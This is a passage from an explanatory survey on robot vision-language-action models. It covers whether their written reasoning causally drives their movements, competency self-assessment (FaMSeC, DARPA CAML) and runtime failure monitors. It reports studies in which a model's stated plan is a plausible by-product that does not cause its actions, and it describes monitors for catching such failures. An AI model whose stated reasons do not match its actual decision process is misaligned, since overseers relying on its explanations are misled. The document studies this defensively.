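Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, explain how to train a model of this kind. They started from π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and a set of recorded demonstrations. Google's Gemini model watched the videos and divided each task into written steps, which the researchers checked. The robot's model then learned to write the whole plan, what it had already done and what it had to do next. The text it learned from was therefore another model's description of what the demonstrator did. Training minimized a weighted sum:

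λ · (error in the text) + (1 − λ) · (error in the movement)

Wu and colleagues gave the two errors equal weight. The first measures how far the text is from Gemini's description, and the second measures how far the movement is from the demonstrator's. Neither measures whether the movement depends on the text, so if the images and the instruction are enough to predict the movement, the network can ignore its text without increasing either error.

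*DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports evidence that a robot's written reasoning may have little effect on what it does. In a test that changed how the robot's actions played out, success fell by 32.0 percentage points for a model that had learned its reasoning only by imitation, and by 31.6 points for a model with no reasoning. The paper therefore adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the text and the movements together when the task succeeds. This encourages the network to use the text if it helps, but the network can also succeed, and be rewarded, without using it.

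### Three different failures

Suppose the hospital robot has to put a patient's medicine on a tray, and the medicine is in the blue cup. If the robot writes "pick up the red cup" and does so, its plan is bad. If it writes "pick up the blue cup" but takes the red one, the plan is good but the robot doesn't follow it. It might also write "pick up the blue cup, because the label matches the patient", but take the blue cup only because it is nearest. This last failure is the hardest to notice, because the words and the behaviour both look right until someone moves the cups and a different one is nearest.

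The models' written reasoning is often wrong, at least in difficult scenes. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) had an AI model, Claude Opus 5, compare written reasoning with the camera images. It judged 24.1% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts and 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's to be wrong. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that a stopped vehicle was blocking its lane when there was none. In another, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a pot when its gripper was empty. They built their dataset from scenes where a model's texts contradicted each other from one attempt to the next, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary scenes. The rates also depend on the judge. On a sample of 100 driving scenes, a second AI model found errors in 32.2% of the texts.

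### Checking whether the words and the movement agree

Wu and colleagues studied cases where a robot makes a good plan but doesn't carry it out. They used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. On familiar tasks, one version of their model always wrote a correct plan, so its failures came from the movements. For example, the model could write that it needed to pick up the soup, but then reach for the cream cheese.

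To address this, the researchers checked movements before the robot made them. After writing each step, the model proposed 10 sequences of movement, and a simulator predicted where each would lead. GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, then compared the predicted results with the written step, and the robot carried out the first sequence whose predicted result matched. On familiar tasks, this method succeeded 94–97% of the time. When the researchers changed the camera angle and the background, success fell to 45%, still more than 17 percentage points higher than the next-best method.

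The check makes the robot's behaviour depend on the text even if the network ignores the text, because a movement that doesn't match it is unlikely to pass. But the check can't detect a bad plan. If the robot writes "pick up the red cup", the check will select a movement that does that, even if the plan is wrong. GPT-4o was given only the image from the start of the task and the predicted final image, to save time, so it could miss a spill in between. The predictions were unusually accurate because they came from copies of the same simulator that ran the test. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and either could be wrong.

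Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, looked for where a model's reasoning becomes inconsistent. They trained a driving model to write a description of the scene, a reason for the next manoeuvre and the manoeuvre itself, and then to produce a path for the car. Gemini judged whether five pairs of these stages were consistent, and a text passed only if all five pairs were. The researchers also trained a smaller model on Gemini's judgements and used it to reward consistent reasoning during reinforcement learning. The table compares a model trained only by imitation with the same model after this extra training, on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany.

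| Consistency checked | Imitation only | With extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images and scene description | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Scene description and reason | 68.5% | 86.4% |
| Reason and manoeuvre | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60.1% | 82.5% |
| Reason and path | 43.2% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 61.4% |

The model was already good at writing a manoeuvre that fitted the reason it gave. It was much worse at describing what the cameras showed and at carrying out the manoeuvre it had written. Someone who read only the text would have missed most of these errors.

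Training on path accuracy alone raised the share of fully consistent results to 43.4% and produced paths about 4% closer to the human driver's than the consistency training did. The gain in consistency may be smaller than it looks, because Gemini both supplied the training judgements and graded the results. In four of the five checks, Gemini agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

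Foutter and colleagues also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. Their model recognized the hazard and responded consistently in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this difference of about two scenes as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, a model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

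Even perfect consistency between a robot's text and its movement wouldn't show that the text caused the movement. Foutter and colleagues prove that reasoning has to be consistent if every decision passes through it, but they stress that the reverse isn't true. A network can choose a path directly from the images and separately write a sensible account of it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a case like this when it compared driving models. The text of a model called ORION agreed best with its driving, but changing the text showed that it had no causal role. Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less well with its driving but strongly influenced it. Comparing only text and driving would therefore favor ORION, although its text revealed less about why it acted.

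*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about other driving models, describing their written reasoning as a plausible by-product that didn't cause the planned path. When the researchers put false information in GPT-4o's text input, it still described the scene correctly, but its planned path followed the false information.

### Changing the plan to see whether the movement changes

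The most direct way to test whether a robot follows its stated plan is to change the plan and keep everything else the same. Xie and colleagues did this with a numerical plan. They trained the vision-language part of π0.5 to produce waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. The action expert received each waypoint, but it also received the images and the instruction. The researchers then replaced the target position with the arm's current position. If the action expert depended on the plan, the arm should have stayed roughly where it was.

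Because the movement also varies with the random noise, they measured the effect as a ratio:

S = typical change in movement when the target is erased ÷ typical change when only the noise is different

S was 0.6%, so erasing the target made almost no difference. Changing the main camera image gave a ratio of 281%, and changing the instruction gave 158%. Erasing every target in 500 simulated runs didn't reduce the success rate. The robot completed 91.0% of the tasks and had a plan that people could inspect, but it hardly used the target positions.

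The obvious remedy was to feed the target directly into every layer of the action expert. This raised S to 348%, but success fell to 15%. In the demonstrations, the distance to the target is almost exactly the sum of the movements that the network has to predict, so the network could learn to rely on the target and make too little use of the images, which left it unable to correct mistakes. Xie and colleagues then made the targets inaccurate during training, hid them 15% of the time, and limited the more direct connection to the early stages of removing noise. S fell to 42.6%, success rose to 96.2%, and erasing the targets lowered success by 7.4 points.

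The plan now affected the movement, but the robot still completed almost 89% of the tasks without the targets. The researchers trained each version only once and had added the waypoints themselves, so the result doesn't show that the original π0.5 ignores its plans. In 60 trials on a real robot, the improved version succeeded 51 times and the earlier one 46 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

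Karnik and colleagues ran a similar test on a model's written reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its reasoning mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight on. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop. They also built a program that corrects the reasoning as the model writes it. In 300 difficult driving simulations, the program cut the share with a collision from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 simulations, the share fell by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

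The same approach didn't raise DeepThinkVLA's success rate, which stayed at about 78%, even though the share of correct statements about whether it was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%. In a separate test of 100 tasks, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Replacing the text changed the gripper commands in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, but the changes didn't correspond to the meaning of the words.

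When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise hardly moved. The cases with little movement are hard to interpret, because a gripper that already holds an object doesn't need to close again. It is harder to explain why the gripper moved the wrong way more often than the right way.

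However, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that DeepThinkVLA does use its text in some situations. They chose 10 simulated tasks set in the same scene, so the images alone don't reveal which task the robot should do. They then replaced the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran each combination 600 times.

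| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points and helped in all 10 tasks. Nothing else identified the right task, so the reasoning text must have influenced the movements. It didn't fully make up for the wrong instruction, though, as success remained 38.0 points below the normal rate. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the test that the gap would be 5 to 15 points.

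The two sets of results are compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so DeepThinkVLA could often work out what to do without its written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the instruction correct but named the wrong objects in the reasoning. Success fell by about 20 points in the tasks where only language identified the goal, but by 3 to 6 points in three other groups of tasks. The smaller test by Karnik and colleagues could have missed a drop of 3 to 6 points. Whether a stated plan is faithful can therefore depend on the situation as well as the network. If a hospital tested its robot with one cup on the table, it would learn little about whether the robot follows its written reasoning when there are five cups.

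These tests can show that the text affects the movement, but not that it gives the whole reason. For example, the robot might use the words "blue cup" to choose a cup and ignore the words "because the label matches the patient". To test the stated reason, someone would have to swap the labels and see whether the robot chose a different cup.

### Looking inside the network

Another approach, called mechanistic interpretability, is to study the network's internal representations, the numbers it computes between receiving images and producing movement. Researchers look for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, such as "the gripper is holding a cup", or change part of the computation and observe the effect. A pattern that appears whenever the robot holds a cup shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. If changing the pattern made the robot behave as if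 its hand were empty, that would be much stronger evidence that the network uses the information.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies this approach to two VLAs with separate action experts. It examines where in the network language affects movement, and finds that the models differ in how sensitive they are to changes in language. The researchers compared the altered movements with the original demonstration, which they note can show whether and where language influences movement, but not whether the network interprets the language correctly. They describe only a handful of earlier studies that look inside VLAs, so engineers can't yet rely on such methods to certify why a robot acted.

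Interpretability may become more important if robots stop reasoning in words. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) argues that language is too coarse to control movement, because a step such as "pick up the cup" covers many bursts of movement and gives little guidance on the next one. The paper's model reasons in lists of numbers instead. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model also has to use those numbers to predict the right movements, which encourages reasoning that is useful for action. On a simulated benchmark that changes objects, positions, instructions and goals, the model averaged 64.0% success, compared with 58.0% for π0.5. But people can't read its reasoning, and the copy checks only whether the numbers help to predict movement, not whether the plan is sensible.

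### Leaving the plan to an explicit planner

Engineers can also use learned models to interpret instructions and images, and leave the choice of steps to an explicit planner. LIMP, described earlier, works this way by translating instructions into temporal logic. If the hospital robot used such a system, its planner would choose the blue cup because its model contained the facts that the blue cup holds the medicine and the medicine has to go on the tray. This would be the actual reason for the choice, and the robot could answer "why not the red cup?" by planning again with the red cup.

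The learned parts before and after the planner can still fail. If the vision model misreads the label, the planner will choose the wrong cup, and its stated reason will be faithful but false. A learned skill then has to move the hand, and the plan may have little influence on it. Experiments by Xie and colleagues show how this can happen when the skill receives a target but can also see the images. Hiding the images would force the skill to follow the target, but the hand could no longer adjust if the cup moved.

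A hybrid system also works only on tasks that its planning model can describe, whereas a VLA can attempt an instruction that nobody has modelled. For a task as limited as delivering medicine, building the model may be worthwhile because it makes the choice of cup easy to check. Engineers would still need to test the movement separately. For instance, they could change the planned target from the blue cup to the red one, keep the instruction and the scene the same, and see which cup the hand reaches for.

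## How a robot estimates its competence before it starts

Ward staff who need medicine within 100 seconds would like to know, before the robot leaves the pharmacy, whether it will arrive in time. To estimate this, the robot has to represent the task, its own abilities, the conditions along the route and a standard of success set by people. The corridor is blocked one time in five, so the robot should report an 80% chance of meeting a 100-second deadline by that route. For a 200-second deadline, it should report 100%, because even a blocked trip takes only 180 seconds.

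### Planning with uncertain knowledge

A robot will misjudge a task if it treats guesses about the world as facts. The planner in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2013) works with beliefs, which are probability distributions over possible states of the world. Its goals are sets of beliefs, so "the cup is on the tray" might become "the probability that the cup is on the tray is at least 95%". The planner works backwards from the goal to find what the robot would need to believe before each action, so its plans can include actions that only gather information. The system ran in simulation and on a real PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms.

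*Knowing the unknown* (Knight, 2013) gives the example of a robot taking a box of cereal from a shelf. If the robot is too unsure of the box's position to grasp it, the robot first takes a closer look.

The hospital robot could use the same reasoning. Suppose it can check the corridor from the pharmacy door in five seconds and take the service route if the corridor is blocked. The trip would take 5 + 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 71 seconds on average, compared with 84 for entering the corridor without looking. Checking would save time if it took less than 18 seconds. The longest trip would take 95 seconds, so the robot would always meet the 100-second deadline.

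Planning every stage of a long task in this way takes a lot of computing, so the system starts work once it has planned the first stage. Kaelbling told Knight that this can lead to silly mistakes, such as carrying a plate to a table that has no room for it. Starting early also gives the robot little basis for estimating its chance of completing the whole task. The robot represents its uncertainty about the cereal box, but it doesn't assess whether its planner and model are good enough for the job.

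### What the DARPA programme produced

DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance. Field (2019) reports that the programme's manager, Jiangying Zhou, wanted machines to tell people which conditions they handle well and which they have little experience of. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, DARPA planned three years of research and one year of demonstrations.

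Israelsen and colleagues list four measures used in the programme. Coverage is whether the system captures everything that influences its competence, and correctness is whether it knows the effect of each influence. Fidelity is whether it predicts its level of competence accurately, and reliability is whether it then maintains that level.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) reports one team's second-year results. The team's system identified more than 95% of the conditions that controlled competence. It correctly predicted which strategy the learning agent would use in 90% of trials, and in 100% when it predicted a distribution of likely strategies instead. The increase is unsurprising because a distribution is harder to contradict than a single prediction. The team was also evaluating its own system. Predicting which strategy an agent will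 use is different from predicting whether it will succeed.

Another product was MindfuL, which BAE Systems developed with MIT. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reports that the first release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not trained for. This is useful but limited, because a robot may do well in an unfamiliar place or badly in a familiar one.

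### Five factors in a robot's confidence

DARPA also helped fund Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework Israelsen and colleagues present in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. FaMSeC divides a robot's confidence into five factors, each judged by its own standard.

| Factor | What it assesses | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Whether the likely results meet the standard | How often will the medicine arrive within 100 seconds? |
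| Solver quality | Whether the planner finds good enough plans | How much better would a slower, more thorough planner do? |
| Model quality | Whether the planning model fits reality | Is the corridor really blocked one time in five? |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Whether the planner is working on the task people want done | Does the ward care about average time or punctuality? |
| Past experience | What earlier attempts show | How did this robot and others do on similar trips? |

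FaMSeC looks at the combined effect of a robot's design assumptions on its results, instead of listing and checking each assumption. Israelsen and colleagues argue that a complex robot relies on an enormous number of assumptions, and that nobody can know in advance which will matter. A failed assumption may also change the chance of success without ruling success out. FaMSeC borrows from engineering the idea that confidence in a design grows with the margin above the requirement and shrinks with uncertainty.

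The framework covers the robot's decisions and assumes that its perception is accurate, so a high score wouldn't rule out a misread label. Israelsen and colleagues have developed formulas for two of its five factors, expected outcome and solver quality. A survey, *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), had already reported quantitative versions of both. The other three factors still lack a general method.

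### Calculating the expected outcome

To assess the expected outcome, the robot simulates its plan many times and compares the results with a minimum acceptable value, z*. Let z be the result of one run, with higher values better, and let f(z) be the distribution of results. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average amount by which results exceed the standard, counting runs that fall short as zero. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, counting successful runs as zero:

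UPM = ∫ (z − z*) · f(z) dz, over z above z*

LPM = ∫ (z* − z) · f(z) dz, over z below z*

In its simplest form, the score is

I_O = (UPM − LPM) ÷ (UPM + LPM)

I_O ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. With a 100-second deadline, a robot taking the corridor arrives 40 seconds early on 80% of trips and 80 seconds late on the rest. UPM is 0.8 × 40 = 32 and LPM is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so I_O is (32 − 16) ÷ (32 + 16), or about 0.33. With a 200-second deadline, the robot is never late and I_O is 1.

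The score of 0.33 reflects the size of the margins and is not a probability. To get the 80%, the robot counts only how often it succeeds. Israelsen and colleagues offer a version of the score based on the odds of success, which here are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. They recommend the odds for tasks that either succeed or fail, and the margins when it matters how far a result is from the standard. A ward with a strict deadline would probably find the 80% more useful.

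Using the margins can also hide rare but severe failures. A route that is 20 seconds early on 99 trips in 100 and 990 seconds late on the other has a UPM of 19.8 and an LPM of 9.9. It scores 0.33, the same as the corridor, although few ward staff would consider the two equivalent. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest giving more weight to large deviations or using separate thresholds for gains and losses. The score also stays at 1 when no run misses the deadline, whatever the margin. The corridor scores 1 with a 181-second deadline, which leaves a blocked trip one second to spare, and also with a one-hour deadline.

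The framework's main test is a simulated truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The truck gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and loses 100 for every step it spends on the road. The standard is to break even, so the truck has to arrive within 10 steps without being caught. In 10,000 simulated runs of one typical problem, the truck was caught slightly more often than it arrived, and the score was below zero. The truck was following the best possible policy, so the low score reflected the difficulty of the task.

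Israelsen and colleagues then compared three road networks, with 1,000 runs on each. The score was −1 on a map where the truck could not avoid capture, higher but still negative on a map with a few escape routes, and positive on a map with several. However, the points combine speed with safety. A truck keeps losing points while it evades the gang, so the score mainly measures whether it can arrive quickly. To assess other abilities, the evaluator could score them separately or rank the possible outcomes, for example from "never arrives" to "arrives late" to "arrives on time".

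### Comparing the planner with a better one

A poor result may come from a hard task or a poor planner. A measure called solver quality helps tell these apart by comparing the robot's planner with a trusted one, usually a more thorough program that is too slow to run on the robot. Engineers run the trusted planner on many practice tasks and use the results to train a model that predicts how well the trusted planner would do on a new task. The robot then simulates its own planner on the new task and compares the results with that prediction.

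Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, based the comparison on the Hellinger distance H, which measures how little two distributions overlap. If P and Q are the distributions of total reward r for the two planners, then

H² = 1 − ∫ √(P(r) · Q(r)) dr

H is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let μ_C be the average reward of the robot's planner (the candidate), μ_T the average for the trusted planner, and R the range of rewards across the practice tasks. The solver score is

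M = ± √(|μ_C − μ_T| ÷ R) · H

I_S = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−5M))

M is positive if the robot's planner does better on average and negative if it does worse. I_S is 1 if the planners are equally good, and it approaches 0 or 2 as the robot's planner becomes much worse or much better. The 2018 paper and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* both print M ÷ 5 where this formula has 5M. Dividing would keep I_S between 0.90 and 1.10 for any M from −1 to 1, but both papers describe I_S as nearly reaching 0 and 2 in that range, so the intended term is probably 5M. The later paper also reverses the difference in averages, which would give better planners lower scores.

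Suppose the trusted planner takes 100 seconds on average to cross the hospital and the robot's planner takes 120, both with a standard deviation of 10 seconds and a roughly bell-shaped distribution. H is then about 0.63. If times on the practice tasks span 400 seconds, I_S is 0.66. If they span 40 seconds, the same 20-second delay matters more and I_S falls to 0.20.

The doughnut truck's planner simulates possible futures up to a set number of steps ahead, called its depth. On a road network with 13 intersections, planners with depths of 6 to 10 did about as well as the trusted planner, which had a depth of 9, while those with depths of 1 to 3 did much worse. On a network with 45 intersections and a trusted depth of 25, only depths of 22 and 28 came close. A planner that is good enough for one building may therefore be inadequate for a larger one, and the robot could find this out before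 it sets off.

Planning further ahead didn't always help. On the larger network, a depth of 1 scored 0.83, better than depths of 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that planners at these depths lost points because their search was deep enough to make them wait but too shallow to find a good route.

In further tests, two neural networks trained on 341 random road networks predicted the trusted planner's results. When the truck moved in the intended direction only a quarter of the time, a planner with a depth of 3 scored slightly higher than the trusted one, whose depth was 8. The trusted planner is therefore only a reference point, and a high solver score means little on the kinds of task where that planner does badly.

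The robot needs to report both factors together. On the easiest of the three maps, Israelsen and colleagues also tested a policy from a planner that had not finished its calculations. Every simulated run fell short, so the expected-outcome score was −1. The prediction was correct, but someone who saw only that number might blame the roads, when the solution was to give the planner more time.

### Why the other three factors are hard

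When a robot estimates its expected outcome and solver quality, it assumes that its planning model is correct. The remaining factors concern whether people built the right model, and the robot has less to compare that model with.

To judge its model's quality, a robot can compare the model's predictions with records of what happened. Standard statistical tests can make this comparison when the model lists the probability of each change from one state to another. Choosing a test is harder when the model is a neural network or a complex simulation. A robot also has no records before its first trip in a new building. Engineers could instead check that the model has certain properties, such as allowing the robot to reach its destination with some minimum probability, but this doesn't show that the model's probabilities are accurate.

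Alignment with the user's intent has two parts. Correctness is whether the robot ranks outcomes as the user would, and researchers can partly assess it with methods that infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Coverage is whether the model includes everything that matters to the task. If the hospital's model has no variable for a patient's identity, no choice of rewards can penalize giving medicine to the wrong person. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that can measure coverage. Any such measure would have to give the same score to different models that describe the task equally well.

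Past experience can reflect things that nobody put in the model. In the doughnut example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to give up long chases and wait in ambush instead, and another company's truck might encounter this first. It is hard to decide how much one robot's experience on one task should change another's confidence on a different task. The paper offers ideas but no formula.

### A precise report from a wrong model

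Suppose building work has raised the blockage rate to 40%, but the robot's model still uses 20%. With a 100-second deadline, the robot reports an 80% chance of success for the corridor, when the true chance is 60%. It reports an I_O of 0.33, while the correct model would give (24 − 32) ÷ (24 + 32), or about −0.14.

Running more simulations doesn't correct the estimate. After 10,000 simulated trips, the statistical error is less than one percentage point either way, but the simulations still use the wrong blockage rate. A higher solver score doesn't help either, because even a perfect planner would use the same wrong rate. How much an error in the model matters depends on the standard for success. With a 200-second deadline, for example, the report of 100% is still correct, because the robot arrives in time whether or not the corridor is blocked.

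The robot could eventually detect the problem from its trip records. If the corridor was blocked on 8 of the last 20 trips, the robot could calculate that a true blockage rate of 20% would produce 8 or more blockages only about 3% of the time. The model-quality factor needs this kind of check, which the robot could also make during a trip.

Another check is to score the reports with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the robot reports 80% and succeeds on 60% of trips, its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. Reporting 60% would lower this to 0.24. The score measures only how accurate the reports are, so a robot that reports 0% before every trip gets a perfect score of 0 even if it fails every time.

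### Learning from experience and feedback

A robot can also learn where it does well without simulating the task. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, used a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers, so that similar places have similar lists. If D is the distance from the current place to the most similar one the robot has seen, then

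P(known) = exp(−D² ÷ S²)

They set S using a large collection of photographs, so that related places such as a park and a forest get a value of about 0.5. At a distance of 2S, P(known) is less than 2%. When P(known) is below a chosen threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. Otherwise it uses the answer for the most similar place it knows.

The demonstration used images recorded by a robot as it drove through an office building looking for people. The robot asked for feedback in the first corridor, where people stood in plain view, and a person judged it competent. It then applied this answer to other corridors. In a lab room, where chairs and desks partly hid people, it asked again and learned that it was not competent. When the robot repeated the route, it recognized both kinds of place and didn't need to ask.

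This method doesn't need a planning model, and it can detect weak perception, which FaMSeC leaves out. But the evidence comes from one route through one building, repeated with the same kinds of rooms, and the paper gives no error rates. The method also assumes places that look alike are equally difficult, but the hospital corridor looks the same from the pharmacy whether trolleys block it 20% or 40% of the time. A single label such as "competent" doesn't specify whether the deadline is 100 or 200 seconds, so the robot would need new feedback whenever the standard changed.

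Burghouts and colleagues also describe a version that starts with general statements from experts, such as "not competent in nature". A park looks like a forest, and "forest" is close in meaning to "nature", so the robot infers that it may have trouble in a park. This saves some early questions but relies on the experts knowing the robot's weaknesses.

Other researchers have used human feedback to teach robots how much autonomy to use in different conditions. Israelsen and colleagues point out that these methods aim to improve performance on one task. The methods don't produce an estimate that a supervisor could use to compare many tasks.

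### When the robot itself has changed

All these estimates can become wrong if the robot's body changes. Suppose a worn wheel makes the hospital robot 15% slower. The service route now takes 90 ÷ 0.85, or about 106 seconds, so the robot misses the 100-second deadline every time. The corridor route takes about 71 seconds when the corridor is clear, so it still succeeds on 80% of trips. A robot that doesn't know about the wheel will still report a 100% chance of success for the service route.

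To avoid this, the robot needs a model of its own body as well as one of the building. The self model that Fisher and colleagues proposed could serve this purpose. Israelsen and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that uses structured knowledge of its own systems to diagnose faults and reconfigure itself. They also describe "robot vitals", a method that monitors a robot's physical signals for changes that may indicate a drop in performance. After detecting a fault, the robot also has to calculate its effect on the task. The hospital robot could measure its speed in the first few metres outside its charging bay, update the travel times in its planning model and run the simulations again.

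A robot that learns only from feedback about places could blame the service route for delays caused by the worn wheel. After several late deliveries, it would classify the route as a place where it is not competent, and it might keep avoiding the route after a mechanic replaced the wheel. With a body model, it could attribute the delays to the wheel and restore its confidence after the repair.

### Predicting whether a learned policy will succeed

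FaMSeC depends on predicting the full range of outcomes, which Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge is much harder for policies that have no model of the world. Many of the VLAs described earlier have no such model. One solution is to train a separate network to predict the results of the policy's actions, then run the policy inside that network. Israelsen and colleagues cite work by Acharya, Russell and Ahmed that did this for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and report that it produced calibrated long-term forecasts of success and failure. The forecasts still depend on the learned model, so they can fail in the same way as the hospital robot's 80% figure.

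Another method, conformal prediction, gives a calibrated probability that the total reward over a given period will fall within a range the user chooses.

The simplest estimate is the policy's success rate in earlier trials. If a robot picks up the right cup in 40 out of 50 trials, its success rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That figure applies only to similar conditions. The simulated robot that Wu and colleagues tested succeeded less than half as often once the camera angle and background changed, so an estimate based on the familiar tasks would have been far too high. Testing every combination of conditions quickly requires a large number of trials. Ten arrangements of cups under five kinds of lighting would need 2,500 trials at 50 each. An estimate for a new combination therefore depends on judging which earlier trials resemble it.

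## How a robot notices during a task that it is failing

An estimate made at the pharmacy can be wrong by the time the hospital robot is halfway to the ward, for example because someone has left trolleys in the corridor or a wheel has started to slip. To detect such changes, the robot needs a runtime monitor, which raises an alarm when something is wrong. An alarm is most useful before the failure happens, so the monitor has to rely on signs that tend to come before a failure, although these also appear on many trips that go well.

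### Comparing observations with predictions

A robot that simulates its task in advance can save the results and compare them with what it later sees. Conlon and colleagues measure the mismatch with a surprise index, which is the total probability of outcomes that are less likely under the model than the observed one. It ranges from 0 for the most surprising observations to 1 for the least.

Suppose the hospital robot's model predicts how many trolleys will be in view at the corridor entrance: none with a probability of 80%, one with 12%, two with 5%, three with 2% and four with 1%. If the robot sees one trolley, the less likely outcomes add up to 8%, so the index is 0.08. If it sees two, the index is 0.03. The monitor uses the index as follows:

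1. Before the task, the robot simulates it, stores the predictions for each moment and reports its confidence.
2. During the task, the robot calculates the surprise index for each quantity it monitors and takes the lowest.
3. If the lowest index is below 0.05, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state, replaces the stored predictions and reports its new confidence.

Two trolleys would therefore trigger a new assessment. If they block the corridor, the robot's confidence of meeting a 100-second deadline falls from 80% to zero. If they stand against the wall with room to pass, the estimate may not change, and the robot has lost only some computing time.

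Conlon and colleagues tested whether it helps a robot to reassess its confidence during a task. Their simulated robot delivered cargo to whichever of three destinations it was most confident of reaching. Craters could break the robot, and dust interfered with its sensors. When the researchers moved these obstacles shortly after the start, the robot that reassessed its confidence completed significantly more of its 100 deliveries than one that assessed it only at the start. When the obstacles stayed where they were, the two did equally well. The test was favourable because the robot's model had exactly the same rules of movement as the simulated world, and only its map could be wrong.

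The surprise test is also applied to each observation separately, so it can miss a slow change. If building work doubles the blockage rate from 20% to 40%, no single trip will look strange. To detect this, the robot would have to compare its records over many trips, as described earlier.

### Checking the assumptions behind the design

Another kind of monitor checks whether the conditions the robot's programs depend on still hold. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues call this assumption-alignment tracking in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. The robot's designers list each program's assumptions and write a small checker for each one, which reports "true" or "false" at every step.

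The simulated robot had to find its way through a maze to a charger, using an overhead camera. The mapping program assumed that the camera image had little noise and that nothing else was the same colour as the robot or the charger. The planner assumed that the obstacles stayed still, and the controller assumed that the robot drove straight and at the expected speed.

Some checkers test what a program produces instead of what it receives. For example, a mapping program should put a stationary wall in the same place each time. If the wall moves around on the map, something is wrong, even if the designers never thought of the cause. This partly makes up for nobody being able to list every assumption.

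A failed assumption may also make no difference to the task, so the robot estimates the effect from experience. When all the assumptions hold, it predicts its remaining time in seconds as

4n + 1.2d ÷ v

where n is the number of straight segments in its planned path, d is the length of the path and v is its top speed. For a path of 100 m in five segments at 5 m/s, the prediction is 20 + 24 = 44 seconds. The robot then looks up the 15 moments in its past runs when the checkers' recent reports were most similar. If those runs took about twice as long as predicted, a robot that has just set off will expect to need about 88 seconds.

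Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, varying the camera's noise and distortion and the robot's speed and steering. The correlation between the rate of assumption violations and the time taken was between 0.78 and 0.89, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. However, the researchers introduced the same kinds of fault that their checkers were designed to detect, so the relationship may be weaker for unanticipated faults. They also did not check the assumption that the camera was in its expected position, because it was too difficult to verify.

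### Reading warning signs in a learned policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually comes without a list of assumptions to check or predictions to compare with reality. Researchers therefore look for signs of failure in the network's internal numbers, called features or activations, or in the movements it proposes.

Failure monitors are usually compared with SAFE (Gu and colleagues, 2025). SAFE trains a small network on successful and failed runs to turn a VLA's last-layer features, the numbers from which the VLA computes its movements, into a failure score. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does not use failed runs, because collecting them is costly and can be dangerous. The monitor combines two scores and raises an alarm if either is too high.

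The first score measures how far the features f are from those in the training data:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ describes how they vary together. For a single feature, the score D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10, a value of 16 scores 9 when the standard deviation is 2, but 1 when the standard deviation is 6. The monitor always starts the VLA from the same random noise, so any change in the score comes from the robot's sensor readings or its instruction.

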